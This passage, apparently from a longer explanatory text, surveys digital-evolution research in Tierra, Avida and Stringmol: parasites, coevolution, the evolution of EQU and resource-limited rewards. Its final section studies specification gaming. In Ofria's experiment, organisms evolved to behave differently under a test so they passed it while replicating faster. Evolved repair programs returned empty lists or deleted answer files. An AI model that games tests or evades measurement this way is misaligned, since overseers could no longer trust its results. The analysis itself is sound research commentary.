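Ray compared this to a keystone effect, in which one species keeps many others from dying out. In nature, a predator can have this effect by eating the strongest competitor. That explanation does not easily apply to Tierra, because a parasite does not directly harm the host whose code it runs. Ray offered no other mechanism, and he reported only one run of each kind, which is weak evidence for a general effect. A later dissertation, *Increase and Maintenance of Community Diversity by Positive Frequency-dependent Predation*, studied the question using a designed predator that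 lived on processor time acquired from its prey. This predator also produced regular population cycles.

Running a neighbour's code can also benefit both organisms. Ray split the ancestor's program into two organisms, one of 46 instructions that had the copy loop and one of 64 that had the copy procedure. Neither could reproduce alone, but together they formed a stable partnership, each using the other's code. He did not know whether such partnerships ever evolved on their own.

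Ray (1995) observed that parasites generally died out about halfway through runs with high mutation rates, in which programs became compact quickly, but persisted throughout a run with lower rates. They also lasted longer in the two machine languages in which programs shrank less. He concluded that it was harder for ecological interactions to evolve once programs were very compact. One likely reason is that a compact host has little for a parasite to exploit. The 22-instruction organism, for example, has no separate copy procedure for a neighbour to call.

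### Parasites in Avida

Ray's experiments don't establish how parasites affect the long-term evolution of their hosts. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) studied this in Avida, with 50 runs for each main condition. The researchers introduced the parasites themselves and wrote the rules of infection, so the results are evidence about the effects of parasites, not about how parasites arise.

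Hosts in this experiment had to perform at least one of nine logic functions to get the resource they needed to reproduce. A logic function turns one or two strings of bits into another string. EQU, for instance, returns a 1 wherever its two inputs agree. The organisms' language contained only one such operation, NAND, which returns a 0 only where both inputs are 1, so hosts had to build the other functions from it. The researchers measured a function's complexity by the fewest NAND operations it requires, from one for NOT to five for EQU. The shortest program for EQU needs nearly 20 instructions that work together precisely.

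A parasite could infect a host if both performed at least one of the same functions. It then took 80 percent of the host's processor time and used it to copy itself. This is harsher than parasitism in Tierra, where the host keeps all its processor time. All hosts and parasites could perform only the NOT function at the start, and harder functions earned no more reward than easier ones. Each run lasted 500,000 updates, and a host executed 30 instructions per update on average.

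EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 host populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without them. Chance alone can explain why average complexity rose a little without parasites, since hosts began with the simplest function and could only become more complex. When the researchers removed the parasites halfway through a run, complexity ended lower than in populations that kept their parasites, but higher than in those that never had any.

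An arms race in which harder functions give better protection can't explain this, because under the experiment's rules a parasite that performs EQU infects an EQU host as easily as a NOT parasite infects a NOT host. The first new function to evolve was nearly always NAND, which is no more complex than NOT. Hosts could in principle have switched back and forth between these two for ever, with the parasites following them.

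Zaman and colleagues found that the parasites prevented this by keeping their old functions, which the researchers called the parasites' "memory" of earlier hosts. Most hosts performed a single function, since each additional one exposed them to more parasites, but individual parasites often performed four or five. A host that returned to an abandoned function would therefore meet parasites that could still infect it. It could escape only by performing a new function, and once the population had used up the simple ones, a new function was usually more complex.

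They tested the explanation by removing that memory. In each round of a separate experiment, they chose one host mutant that resisted the current parasite, then one parasite mutant that could infect the new host, and discarded all the others. After 50 rounds, the hosts were no more complex than hosts that had evolved without parasites. Producing complex functions therefore took a varied population of parasites, some of which could still infect earlier types of host, rather than repeated attack and defence alone.

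Two further experiments kept the variety of parasites but stopped them from responding to the hosts. In one, the mix of parasite genotypes was fixed as it had been halfway through an earlier run. In the other, the mix changed over time, but only by replaying the changes recorded in an earlier run. Hosts became more complex under both conditions than without parasites, but less complex than when the parasites could evolve in response. The replay experiment is harder to interpret because hosts drove the parasites extinct in 30 runs, which ended the pressure on the hosts. This happened in only three of the 49 populations with a fixed mix, so that experiment is better evidence that the parasites' response matters.

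Parasites also changed how easily hosts could adapt. The researchers made every possible single-instruction change to the most common host of each final population. Changes that replaced one function with another were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites. These hosts performed harder functions, which might explain part of the difference, but the difference remained significant when the researchers compared pairs of hosts with identical functions. Replacing a function in one mutation could let a host evade a parasite without first performing both functions and being open to attack through either.

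The hosts' family trees give firmer support to Ray's result on diversity. Without parasites, the last common ancestor of all the hosts in a final population typically lived 70 percent of the way through the run, so a single lineage had repeatedly replaced the rest. With parasites, it typically lived only 3 percent of the way through, and several lineages coexisted from then on. The mechanism is also clearer than in Tierra. Avida's parasites directly harm their hosts, so when parasites that can infect a common type of host spread, rare types gain an advantage.

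The size of these effects probably depends on how the researchers linked infection to food. A host could escape only by finding another way to obtain its resource, and some ways were more complex than others. If a host could have become immune by changing an arbitrary marker, as a Tierran host might, we would have no reason to expect EQU to evolve.

### When are parasites unavoidable?

Koonin, Wolf and Katsnelson (2017), in *Inevitability of the emergence and persistence of genetic parasites*, argue that almost any system of replicators will produce parasites. They divide a replicator's information into the code for its copying machinery and a signal by which that machinery recognises what to copy. If the signal does not cover all of the copying code, a replicator can lose some of that code and still be recognised. Others then copy it faster because it is shorter. The 45-instruction parasite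 in Tierra arose through a similar loss, although in Tierra the signal marks the copy procedure itself and the parasite has to search for it.

A replicator could protect itself by making the recognition signal cover all its copying code, so that any deletion from that code would also destroy the signal. But such thorough checking would slow reproduction and bring no benefit while there are no parasites. Replicators with looser checks would then take over, and parasites could arise again.

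The authors express the trade-off in a simple model. Let q be the number of times faster a parasite replicates than its host when neither faces any defence. A defence of strength d divides the parasite's copying rate by 1 + d, but it also divides the host's by 1 + ad, where a measures the cost. Before any parasite appears, the host population is steady, so the host's births just balance its deaths. If both types die at the same rate, a rare parasite fails to spread only if its copying rate is below the host's:

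q / (1 + d) < 1 / (1 + ad)

which gives

(1 + d) / (1 + ad) > q

Without a defence, d is 0 and the left side is 1, so any parasite that replicates faster than its host can invade. If a is less than 1, a stronger defence raises the left side, but never above 1/a. If q is 1.7, as in the estimate for Tierra, no defence works unless a is below about 0.59. With the same q, a defence of strength 0.85 is enough if a is 0.1. These numbers only illustrate the condition, since the model describes replicators that copy each other, while Tierra's hosts copy themselves.

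The model's outcome depends heavily on q. If time slices were proportional to size, Tierra's parasite would replicate slightly more slowly than its host, so q would be just under 1. Parasites would still arise by mutation, but in this model they could not spread, even in a population without defences.

Koonin and colleagues also argue from thermodynamics that defence must use energy, because erasing information always does. Eric van Nimwegen, whose review is published with the paper, accepted the evolutionary argument but thought the physics was irrelevant to it. He pointed out that replicators dissipate energy whatever they do, and that there is no reason to think evolution minimises this. He also objected that the argument did not cover every conceivable replicator. Koonin and colleagues defended the physics but agreed that they had no mathematical proof. Their main conclusion does not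 depend on the physics, since it requires only that a defence take some time or space, as the hyperparasite's repeated self-measurement does.

Programs in the Stringmol system went through the cycle that this argument predicts. Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021), in *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, describe short programs that copy other programs that bind to them, instead of copying themselves. Parasites, which bind and get copied but copy nothing in return, appeared almost at once. In earlier experiments, where any program could meet any other, parasites had driven whole populations extinct. In the new experiments, the programs were on a grid and could meet only their neighbours, but 12 of 20 runs still ended in extinction.

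In the surviving runs, the programs evolved to replicate more slowly. Before copying its partner, a program overwrote itself with its own code. This changed nothing but took time, and the delay did not depend on the partner's length. If a replicator has 65 instructions and a parasite has 20, and copying time is proportional to length, the parasite replicates 3.25 times as fast. If every replication also includes a delay equal to the time needed to copy 65 instructions, the ratio falls to 130 to 85, or about 1.5. Tierra's fixed overhead of 39 steps has the same effect but is far too small to matter.

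Programs also began to test their partners. In one run that Hickinbotham and colleagues followed in detail, a program handed execution to its partner and copied the partner only if its code handed execution back. Short parasites lacked the necessary instructions and failed the test. New parasites soon passed it because they were damaged replicators, not descendants of the old parasites, and had inherited the right instructions. After the replicators added more tests, only 323 of 5,671 reactions involved parasitism. With parasites rare, the tests gave little advantage, so simpler and shorter replicators spread, and parasites returned.

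### Compartments and access to code

The argument that parasites will arise is stronger than the argument that they will persist. Their persistence depends partly on who can reach the copying machinery. In a well-mixed population, where every replicator can meet every other, parasites can exploit the replicators until none are left to copy anything. In simulations of RNA-like molecules, Takeuchi and Hogeweg (2009), in *Multilevel Selection in Models of Prebiotic Evolution II*, compared enclosing the molecules in compartments like simple cells with letting them spread over a surface, where they formed travelling waves. Both remedies kept the system as a whole stable. On a surface, replicators can move into empty space ahead of the parasites that follow them, as they also did on the Stringmol grid.

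Compartments can even eliminate parasites. *Evolution of linkage and genome expansion in protocells* simulated simple cells in which parasites initially made up a quarter of all genes and replicated 50 percent faster than useful genes. The parasites began to decline in the second generation of cells and had practically vanished after about 16 generations. Parasites still gained on the useful genes within each cell, but chance gave some daughter cells fewer parasites than others, and those cells grew and divided faster. The researchers found no combination of settings at which parasites and useful genes coexisted. Copying faster is therefore not always enough for parasites to persist, though this result is consistent with the claim that they keep arising.

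Tierra has compartments of a kind, but they only stop programs from writing to each other's memory. Ray wrote that the operating system and the instruction set "determine the topology of possible interactions" between organisms. *Studying Evolution with Self-Replicating Computer Programs* uses this point to criticise the excitement about parasites. In Tierra, execution can jump to a nearby program as easily as to another part of the same program, so the appearance of parasites is less remarkable than it first seems.

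The criticism is right about the 45-instruction parasite. If Tierra had confined each template search to the organism's own memory, the mutation at instruction 42 would have produced an organism that could not reproduce. The hyperparasite could not have captured parasites that ran its code, and the social organisms could not have passed execution between them. Every step of the sequence therefore required permission to run a neighbour's code, but parasites also needed hosts whose copy procedure was easy to call, and a slicer that rewarded short genomes.

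Still, the ability to use a neighbour's code did not determine how organisms would use it. The ancestor never used a neighbour's code when its own was intact, because the nearest matching template was always its own. The rules did not specify that a host would trap its parasites by resetting their registers, or that a cheat would intercept cooperating neighbours. Those adaptations are better evidence of what selection can produce than the first parasite, which needed only one flipped bit.

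Closing off access to code would also have failed to prevent other forms of exploitation. The organism that received a double time slice because it requested twice the memory it needed gained an advantage over its neighbours without running any of their instructions.

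## Avida: processor time paid for useful work

Tierra's slicer allocated processor time without regard to what an organism computed. In Avida, an organism that performs a calculation the experimenter has chosen to reward gets more processor time, so it runs faster and reproduces sooner.

### A grid of separate processors

Avida's organisms live on a grid, often 60 by 60 cells, and each cell holds at most one organism. Every organism has a virtual processor with three registers and two stacks, and its genome is circular, so execution returns to the beginning after the last instruction. The usual language has 26 instructions and, like Tierra's, uses templates for jumps. In standard Avida, however, an organism cannot run a neighbour's code, so parasites like Tierra's cannot arise unless researchers write rules for infection.

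When an organism divides, its offspring goes into one of the eight surrounding cells or the parent's own cell, killing any organism already there. The cell is commonly chosen at random from these nine, which gives the parent a one in nine chance of being replaced. Tierra's reaper tended to remove old organisms and those that made errors. In Avida, an organism's age and errors do not affect whether a neighbour's offspring replaces it, although some versions also remove organisms that go too long without reproducing. *Digital Evolution for Ecology Research* (2021), a review of the field, points out that replacement by offspring favours fast copying, because a slow organism is more likely to die before it finishes copying itself.

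Ray called processor time the "energy" of Tierra and memory its "material". In Avida the scarce material is cells. A genome takes up one cell whether it has 50 instructions or 300, so a long program does not crowd out its neighbours as it would in Tierra.

### Merit and fitness

At an average of 30 instructions per organism, a population of 3,600 executes 108,000 instructions in each update, Avida's unit of time. An organism's share of this total depends on the length of its genome, L, and its merit, M, which starts at 1 and rises when it performs rewarded functions:

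share of processor time = L·M / (sum of L·M over all organisms)

If the organism has to execute E instructions to produce one offspring, then its fitness is

fitness = L·M / E

We can also write this as (L/E) × M. L/E is called replication efficiency and measures how economically the organism copies itself. Multiplying by L has the same purpose as the size-neutral setting of Tierra's slicer.

An ancestor of 50 instructions that needs 189 steps to reproduce has a fitness of 50 × 1 / 189, or about 0.26. In a population of identical ancestors, it gets 30 steps per update, so it reproduces every 6.3 updates.

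The formula only predicts how well an organism will do. As Mirmomeni, Punch and Adami (2014) explain in *Is information a selectable trait?*, Avida does not calculate fitness during a run, and organisms either leave offspring or don't. The reward is therefore not a score like the one that ranks timetables in a genetic algorithm. An organism with high merit can still lose to one with less if the code that earns the merit slows its copying too much.

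### The price list

The standard rewards are for the nine logic functions that hosts performed in the parasite experiments. An organism reads random 32-bit strings from its cell, processes them and outputs a result. Avida multiplies the organism's merit by the amount in the last column only if all 32 bits are correct for one of the functions, and it rewards each function only once per organism.

| Function | Output is 1 where | Fewest NAND operations | Merit multiplied by |
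|---|---|---|---|
| NOT | the input is 0 | 1 | 2 |
| NAND | the inputs are not both 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AND | both inputs are 1 | 2 | 4 |
| OR_N | one input is 1 or the other is 0 | 2 | 4 |
| OR | at least one input is 1 | 3 | 8 |
| AND_N | one input is 1 and the other is 0, in a fixed order | 3 | 8 |
| NOR | both inputs are 0 | 4 | 16 |
| XOR | the inputs differ | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | the inputs agree | 5 | 32 |

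The reward is 2ⁿ, where n is the number of NAND operations in the third column. Because the rewards multiply, an organism that performs all nine functions has a merit of 2²⁵, or about 34 million.

But it does not run 34 million times faster than the ancestor did, because merit affects only how the population divides a fixed amount of processor time. The first organism to perform NOT gets about 60 instructions per update while its neighbours get 30. Once they all perform NOT, each gets 30 again. The doubled time slice in Tierra also lost its advantage as it spread.

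### From NAND to EQU

The harder functions contain the easier ones. Here is one way to compute EQU with five NAND operations, using inputs of four bits instead of 32, X = 0011 and Y = 0101:

| Step | Operation | Result | Function performed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X NAND Y | 1110 | NAND |
| 2 | X NAND (result 1) | 1101 | OR_N |
| 3 | Y NAND (result 1) | 1011 | OR_N |
| 4 | (result 2) NAND (result 3) | 0110 | XOR |
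| 5 | (result 4) NAND (result 4) | 1001 | EQU |

Every intermediate result is also the answer to a rewarded function. An organism that output all of them would multiply its merit by 2 × 4 × 16 × 32 = 4,096, counting OR_N once. If it stopped after the fourth step, it would still have 128 times the merit of an organism that computed nothing.

The program also has to read the inputs, keep intermediate results in the right registers and output the answer. As a result, the shortest one Avida's researchers could write by hand had 19 instructions, and it could not copy itself.

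### EQU in 23 of 50 populations

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues tested whether EQU would evolve from an organism that could only copy itself in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003). They filled each grid with 3,600 identical ancestors. Of the ancestor's 50 instructions, 15 did the copying and the other 35 had no effect. Each instruction copied had a 0.25 percent chance of being replaced through a copying error, and each new genome had a 5 percent chance of an insertion and a 5 percent chance of a deletion. For the ancestor, this comes to an average of 0.225 mutations per offspring. Each run lasted 100,000 updates, or nearly 16,000 generations at the ancestor's speed.

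No single mutation could give the ancestor even the simplest function. EQU nevertheless evolved in 23 of 50 populations.

The populations reached EQU by different routes. Their lineages took between 51 and 721 steps, counting a step as a generation in which an offspring differed from its parent, although 16 well-chosen mutations would have been enough. The first organisms to perform EQU had genomes of 49 to 356 instructions. Their parents could already perform between four and eight of the simpler functions, with a median of seven. Each simpler function was missing from at least one of the 23 parents, so none was indispensable.

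In 19 of the populations, the first organism with EQU differed from its parent by one mutation, and in the other four by two. Most of the necessary code was in place before those mutations. The researchers showed this for the one population they studied in detail by replacing the 60 instructions in the first EQU organism, one at a time, with an instruction that did nothing. EQU stopped working in 35 cases, and 22 of those 35 instructions were also necessary for simpler functions. Eight of the 35 came from the original ancestor and 27 had evolved since, all but one of them before any organism in the lineage could perform EQU.

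In 20 of the 23 populations, the mutation that produced EQU also destroyed at least one function that the parent could perform, and in 13 it made copying less efficient. The reward of 32 usually outweighed these losses. Without that reward, 20 of the 23 mutations would have been harmful.

Lenski and colleagues then removed the rewards for one or two of the eight simpler functions at a time. They tested all eight single functions and all 28 pairs, with ten populations in each of the 36 environments. EQU evolved at least once in every environment and in 124 of the 360 populations (34 percent), compared with 46 percent when every function was rewarded. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), but a real effect of that size would not be surprising, and ten populations per environment are too few to show which functions help most.

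Finally, they rewarded only EQU, and it evolved in none of 50 populations. These populations tested more genotypes on average than those in the original experiment, 21.5 million compared with 12.2 million. Their genomes tended to be smaller, so they reproduced faster. But an organism that got as far as XOR received no reward for it, so selection did not preserve the code. Fifty failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 6 percent, which is still far below the 46 percent in the original experiment.

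### A harmful step in the winning lineage

In the population the researchers studied in detail, EQU appeared at step 111 of the lineage that eventually won. Of those 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 had no effect and 18 lowered it. Most of the harmful steps reduced fitness by less than 3 percent, but two reduced it by more than half.

One of these two came immediately before EQU. At step 110 a mutation destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND, which halved its merit. The next mutation produced EQU and destroyed AND. If M is the merit before either mutation, then

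after losing NAND: M / 2

after gaining EQU and losing AND: (M / 2) × 32 / 4 = 4M

The two mutations together therefore quadrupled merit, although the first alone was a serious handicap.

The harmful mutation might have spread only because it happened to be in the same genome as EQU, which biologists call hitchhiking. To find out, Lenski and colleagues took the first organism that performed EQU and reversed the mutation, which had caused the loss of NAND. The organism could no longer perform EQU, so the new function depended on the mutation in that genome.

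An organism with half the usual merit can still have descendants. Organisms in a stable population leave one offspring each on average, so one that reproduces at half the normal rate should leave about half an offspring. The expected number of organisms with the damaged genotype, counting the first, is then 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or two. There were also two in this run, and one of them had an offspring with the right second mutation before the line died out.

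How lucky was this? Barton and Zuidema (2003), in a commentary on the experiment called *Evolution*, give a formula that lets us estimate it. A harmful mutation that reduces fitness by a fraction s lasts about 1/s generations. If the first mutation occurs at rate μ₁ and the second at rate μ₂, successful pairs arise at a rate of roughly

μ₁·μ₂ / s

In Avida, an instruction mutates during copying with probability 0.0025, and it has 25 alternatives, so the chance of one particular change is 0.0001. With s at one half, a given pair of such mutations should arise about once in 50 million births. A run at the ancestor's speed contains about 57 million births, so any one pair would arise about once per run if the rest of the genome suited it throughout. The rest of the genome suits a given pair only part of the time, but there are many possible pairs, so it is not very surprising that some run succeeds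 this way.

The estimate depends heavily on the mutation rate. If both mutations were a thousand times rarer, the pair would be a million times rarer. Barton and Zuidema therefore thought such pairs were unlikely to matter in most real organisms, though they mention exceptions, such as paired bases in RNA, where one base changes and its partner soon changes to match. They also point out that Avida's organisms reproduce asexually. Offspring inherit the whole genome, so the two mutations stay together, whereas sexual reproduction could separate them.

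Such harmful steps were also uncommon. The mutation immediately before EQU was harmful in five of the 23 populations, and EQU depended on it in three of those five.

### Did the experimenters stack the deck?

Lenski and colleagues wrote that some readers might think they had "stacked the deck" in favor of EQU by rewarding the functions from which an organism could build it. They replied that useful intermediate stages are "precisely what evolutionary theory requires". Darwin never argued that an eye could appear in one step, and in the experiment EQU did not evolve when the intermediate stages earned nothing.

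This is a good reply if the question is whether mutation and selection can build a complex function from simpler ones. The researchers chose the rewards but not the programs, and evolution found many different programs that perform EQU. EQU could also evolve without the rewards for one or two of the simpler functions.

But the reply leaves open how often an environment rewards the intermediate stages. Barton and Zuidema consider the crucial issue in explaining any complex feature to be which variants are within reach and how fit they are. In Avida, the experimenter determines the fitness by setting the reward for each function. Doubling the reward with each NAND operation was also a generous choice, since it made EQU worth having even when an organism lost two or three simpler functions to gain it. Whether evolution will produce a complex skill under another reward system thus depends on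 whether that system rewards partial versions of the skill, which cannot be learned from the EQU experiments.

### Rewards that run out

In these experiments, the reward for a function stayed the same however many organisms performed it. The same program was therefore best for every organism, and one type tended to take over. Adami proposed tying each function to a resource that organisms could use up. Tim Cooper and Charles Ofria studied such a system in 2002 and found that it could support stable communities of different types, each living on different resources.

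Chow, Wilke and colleagues (2004), in *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms*, measured how many species could coexist. They gave each of the nine functions its own resource, which flowed in at a constant rate and drained away in proportion to how much had accumulated. An organism that performed a function used up some of its resource, leaving a smaller reward for the next. The 3,000 organisms did not live on a grid, so each newborn replaced one chosen at random from the whole population. The researchers varied the inflow from 0.1 to 100,000 units per update, with 25 runs at each rate. They defined a species as a cluster of closely related organisms.

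At the lowest inflow there was usually one species, which used none of the nine resources because the reward for computing any function was too small to make up for the time it took. At an inflow of 10, runs averaged about 3.5 species, with a maximum of six. At the highest inflow, a single fast-copying species took over again. Resources were so abundant that one or two easy functions provided all the reward an organism could use, and harder functions were not worth the time.

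In one community of six species, each used more of at least one resource than any other species. One relied on a single resource, while another used five. The researchers had sorted organisms into species only by ancestry, so the differences in resource use are independent evidence that the species were real.

To test whether the community was stable, Chow and colleagues switched mutation off and introduced each species in small numbers into a population of the other five. Each increased until the community reached a balance. A rare species does well because few others are using its main resource, and it loses this advantage as it becomes common. With mutation on, a new species occasionally displaced two old ones at once, after which the number of species often recovered.

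Walker (2012), in *The Evolution of Digital Communities Under Limited Resources*, combined this system with the higher rewards for harder functions. If an organism obtains an amount a of a resource, its merit is multiplied by 2ⁿᵃ, where n is again the number of NAND operations. The amount a cannot exceed 1, at which point the reward is the same as in the original price list. Each performance takes 0.25 percent of the available resource, and another 1 percent drains away per update. If the inflow is I units per update and u organisms perform the function in each update, the supply settles at a level where each gets about

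a = I / (u + 4)

unless this is more than 1. At an inflow of 100, up to 96 organisms per update can therefore earn the full reward. Walker's populations of 3,600 typically went through a generation in about 3.6 updates, so if every organism performed EQU once, about 1,000 would do so in each update. Each would get a tenth of a unit, and the multiplier for EQU would fall from 32 to about 1.4.

Limiting the rewards in this way made EQU evolve more often. It evolved in 167 of 200 populations at an inflow of 100, compared with 67 of 200 when resources were unlimited. Greater diversity doesn't seem to fully explain the increase, although a varied population explores more kinds of program. Diversity was highest at an inflow of about 10, but EQU evolved most often at 100.

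Walker also counted how often mutations produced EQU in runs where EQU earned nothing and the software replaced each such mutation with another. The median was 28.6 times per 1,000 updates at an inflow of 100, but only 2.9 at an inflow of 10 and 3.6 with unlimited resources. The most diverse populations produced EQU no more often than the least diverse ones, so diversity alone cannot be the explanation.

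Another factor, for which Walker found strong evidence, is that organisms lose less merit by giving up an old function when resources are limited. In the lineage that lost AND when it gained EQU, AND had multiplied merit by four, so losing it cut the organism's merit by three quarters. With limited resources, if every organism performs AND and each gets only a tenth of a unit, the multiplier is about 1.15, and losing it cuts merit by about 13 percent. An organism that discovers EQU has an untouched resource to itself, so its merit is multiplied by the full 32. Mutations that trade a common function for a rare one are therefore much more likely to be beneficial.

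### Who pays, and for what

Nobody needed the answers that these organisms computed. The inputs were random numbers, and the computer running Avida could work out EQU for two of them in a couple of machine instructions. The answers helped the organisms only by getting them more processor time.

Avida gives an organism extra processor time if its output matches the correct answer, whether or not that answer is useful to anyone. Most customers, by contrast, pay for a product because they expect it to make them better off. They often have no correct answer to check it against, but they can stop buying it if it turns out to be useless. It is harder to pass an exact check with a poor imitation than to impress a customer with one, although organisms can pass a check in ways its author did not intend.

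The total processor time in Avida also doesn't depend on how much useful work the organisms do. A population of 3,600 gets 108,000 instructions per update whether its members compute all nine functions or none. The experimenter sets the rewarded functions and their rewards before the run, and the organisms cannot add a function or raise a reward. Adami considered it an advantage that the standard system allows "a clean distinction between the population and the environment".

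The distinction is less clear when resources can be depleted. Organisms that perform the same function then reduce the processor time each other receives, much as sellers who crowd into one trade drive down its price. But they still cannot change how fast the resources flow in or which functions are rewarded. A supplier in a market can persuade customers to want its product, or help them earn more money to spend on it. No mutation in Avida could have either effect, so selection could not favour organisms that were good at influencing the system that rewards them.

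## Adaptations that defeated the experimenter's intention

Organisms in Avida cannot change what the experimenter rewards, but they can earn a reward or pass a test in ways the experimenter never meant. Evolution may find a legitimate solution that nobody foresaw, exploit a rule that does not work as its author believed, or produce a trait that scores well on the experimenter's measure but defeats its purpose. These outcomes correspond to three of the four categories into which Lehman and colleagues sorted their anecdotes. The fourth covers resemblances to nature, such as Tierra's parasites.

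An unforeseen solution needs no fix, and a flaw can usually be fixed, but a gap between what the experimenter measures and what the experimenter wants may remain after several fixes.

### Solutions nobody foresaw

In one run of Tierra, Ray found organisms that lacked the ancestor's end marker. They measured the distance from their beginning to a marker in the middle and doubled it, which gave their correct length without relying on any defect in Tierra.

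Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues (2013) describe a more elaborate case from Avida in *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution*. To study how memory evolves, they gave each organism a winding path to follow on its own grid. Each new cell of the path doubled the organism's bonus, and each step off the path cancelled one doubling. Organisms could sense where to turn, but nothing marked the end of the path. The researchers therefore thought the best possible strategy was to go one step too far, sense the empty cell and stop, losing half the bonus.

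In one of 50 populations, an organism evolved that collected the full bonus on paths with right turns. It counted its steps and turned back after 127, so it never left the path. Its counter started at 1, rose by one with each step, and stopped when it matched the position of a particular instruction in the organism's genome, which was 128. A mutation had moved the instruction to that position by inserting another one ahead of it.

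The researchers had used only two paths with right turns, and both had 127 steps after the third turn. When they lengthened one of these paths, the organism turned back before the end. On an unfamiliar path with right turns, it followed the path to the end but failed to replicate. The counter solved the task as the researchers had set it, but it depended on a regularity they had not intended.

### Flaws in the rules

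One Tierran organism doubled its share of processor time by requesting twice the memory it needed. This exploited a flaw, because Ray had intended the slicer not to favor any size. The organism used the same doubling instruction as those that measured half their length, so the code alone is not enough to determine whether a trait is legitimate.

Avida's organisms evolved an unintended way to double their genomes. Reviewers of a paper on sexual reproduction noticed that its data fell into two groups, and the researchers traced this to genome length. Some populations had stayed near the ancestor's 50 instructions, while others had about twice as many. The ancestor's copy loop copies one instruction per pass and then checks whether it has reached the end of the genome. In the lineages with longer genomes, a mutation had added a second copy instruction to the loop, so it checked only after every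 two copies.

A loop that copies two instructions between checks misses the end of a genome with an odd length. With 51 instructions, for example, it has copied 50 after 25 passes and 52 after 26. Because the genome is circular, the 52nd copy is the first instruction again, and copying continues. The loop reaches the end a second time at the 102nd copy. Since 102 is even, the check now detects the end, and the offspring has two copies of the genome. It is unclear whether this helped the organisms, but it at least did them little harm, because Avida gives longer genomes proportionally more processor time.

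### Ofria's test

Charles Ofria's experiment is the clearest case of a trait that passed a test while defeating its purpose. Ofria was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates. Organisms can do better by performing rewarded tasks, which speeds up their replication, or by becoming more robust to harmful mutations. He wanted to study robustness alone, so he tried to prevent replication from getting any faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured how fast the mutant replicated in an isolated test environment. It eliminated the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent and otherwise left it in the population.

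Replication rates stayed constant at first, then started to rise. Ofria eventually discovered that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers, while organisms in the population received random ones. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received the test's numbers. They appeared not to replicate in the test, but in the population they performed rewarded tasks and multiplied faster than their ancestors.

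The system kept these mutants because it eliminated only those that were faster than their parents. Eliminating sterile mutants seemed unnecessary, since a mutant that really cannot reproduce leaves no descendants anyway. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026), for example, mutated language models whose code no longer worked could not reproduce.

Ofria had given an earlier account of the experiment to Discover magazine in 2005, in which the organisms stopped processing numbers during the test rather than stopping replication. Either response would have passed, because an organism that skips its new task during the test looks no faster than its parent. The difference would matter for repairing the test, because a check for mutants that suspiciously failed to replicate would catch organisms that halted completely but not those that only stopped computing.

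Neither account gives the evolved code, but it may have been simple. Suppose a mutant performs a new task only if its first input is smaller than its second. It will perform the task about half the time in the population, where inputs are random, but either always or never in a test with fixed inputs. If the test's first number is the larger one, the mutant never performs the task there and passes every time, even though its code does not check for the test's exact numbers.

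Ofria next drew the test's inputs from the same random distribution as the population's. This helped, but replication rates continued to improve. Organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication, as the mutant in the example would.

### Performing a task half the time

To see why this works, suppose that a task doubles an organism's speed of replication, and that a mutant performs it with probability q, both in the test and in the population. The mutant fails the test if it performs the task there. If an organism that never performs the task has a speed of 1, then

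chance of passing the test = 1 − q

average speed in the population = 1 + q

A mutant that always performs the task never passes. One that performs it half the time has a 50 percent chance of passing. If it passes, its lineage replicates at an average speed of 1.5. The table compares 100 mutants of each kind.

| How often the mutant performs the task | Mutants that pass, out of 100 | Average speed in the population |
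|---|---|---|
| Never | 100 | 1 |
| Half the time | 50 | 1.5 |
| Nine times in ten | 10 | 1.9 |
| Always | 0 | 2 |

The test eliminates half of the mutants that perform the task half the time, but only once, because the system tests new mutants and not exact copies of them. The survivors' advantage compounds with each generation. If their numbers grow by a factor of 1.5 per generation while the number of non-performers stays level, the 50 survivors become 112 after two generations and outnumber the 100 non-performers. Even the ten survivors that perform the task nine times in ten catch up with the non-performers within four generations.

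High mutation rates make the test more effective because every mutated offspring has to pass it again. In the extreme case, every offspring is a mutant and the test compares it with an organism that does not perform the task. The number of half-time performers then changes by a factor of 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 per generation, so they die out. A larger reward can reverse this. If the task multiplies speed by four, as Avida's reward for AND does, their average speed is 2.5 and the factor is 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25, so their number grows. Random inputs therefore make it harder, but not impossible, to benefit from passing the test by chance.

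Tracking replication rates along each organism's line of descent finally worked. The system eliminated, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. Behaving differently in a separate test no longer helped, because the system now measured replication rates over the generations.

### Selection without a plan

Ofria told Discover that the organisms had "tricked" him, and imagined them deciding to "play dead". This describes the result well, but the organisms did not intend to deceive him and had no model of him or the test. Mutations arose regardless of whether they would help an organism pass. The test eliminated mutants when it detected their extra speed, while competition in the population favoured faster mutants whether or not the test could detect them. Mutants that were fast in the population but not in the test did well under both, so their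 descendants became common.

We can write this as a product. If P is a mutant's chance of passing the test and W is the rate at which its line replicates afterwards, its expected success is proportional to

P × W

Ofria wanted P to be zero whenever W was higher than before. But P depended on the mutant's speed in the test, while W depended on its speed in the population, so any mutation that made these two speeds differ could raise W without lowering P. Halting in response to particular numbers was an advantage only because the test existed.

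Whether removing an accidental clue repairs a measure depends on what an organism gains by guessing. In another experiment in the collection, neural networks had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The researchers alternated food and poison, and networks evolved that ignored the objects and ate every other one. Presenting the objects in random order easily solved the problem, because a network that ignores them is then right only about half the time and loses to one that learns. Random inputs did not solve Ofria's problem, because a digital organism that passes only half its tests can still leave more descendants than one that always passes.

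Selection can favour a program that defeats a measure, but a random change can also break a measure without giving the program an advantage. Lehman and colleagues also describe experiments that used evolution to repair faulty programs. In one, the tests checked whether a sorting program's output was in order, and evolution produced a program that always returned an empty list. Selection favoured this program because it scored better than its competitors. In another, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and every candidate then received a perfect score. Because the deletion gave that candidate no advantage over the others, selection would not favour it over harmless code.

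### How often does this happen?

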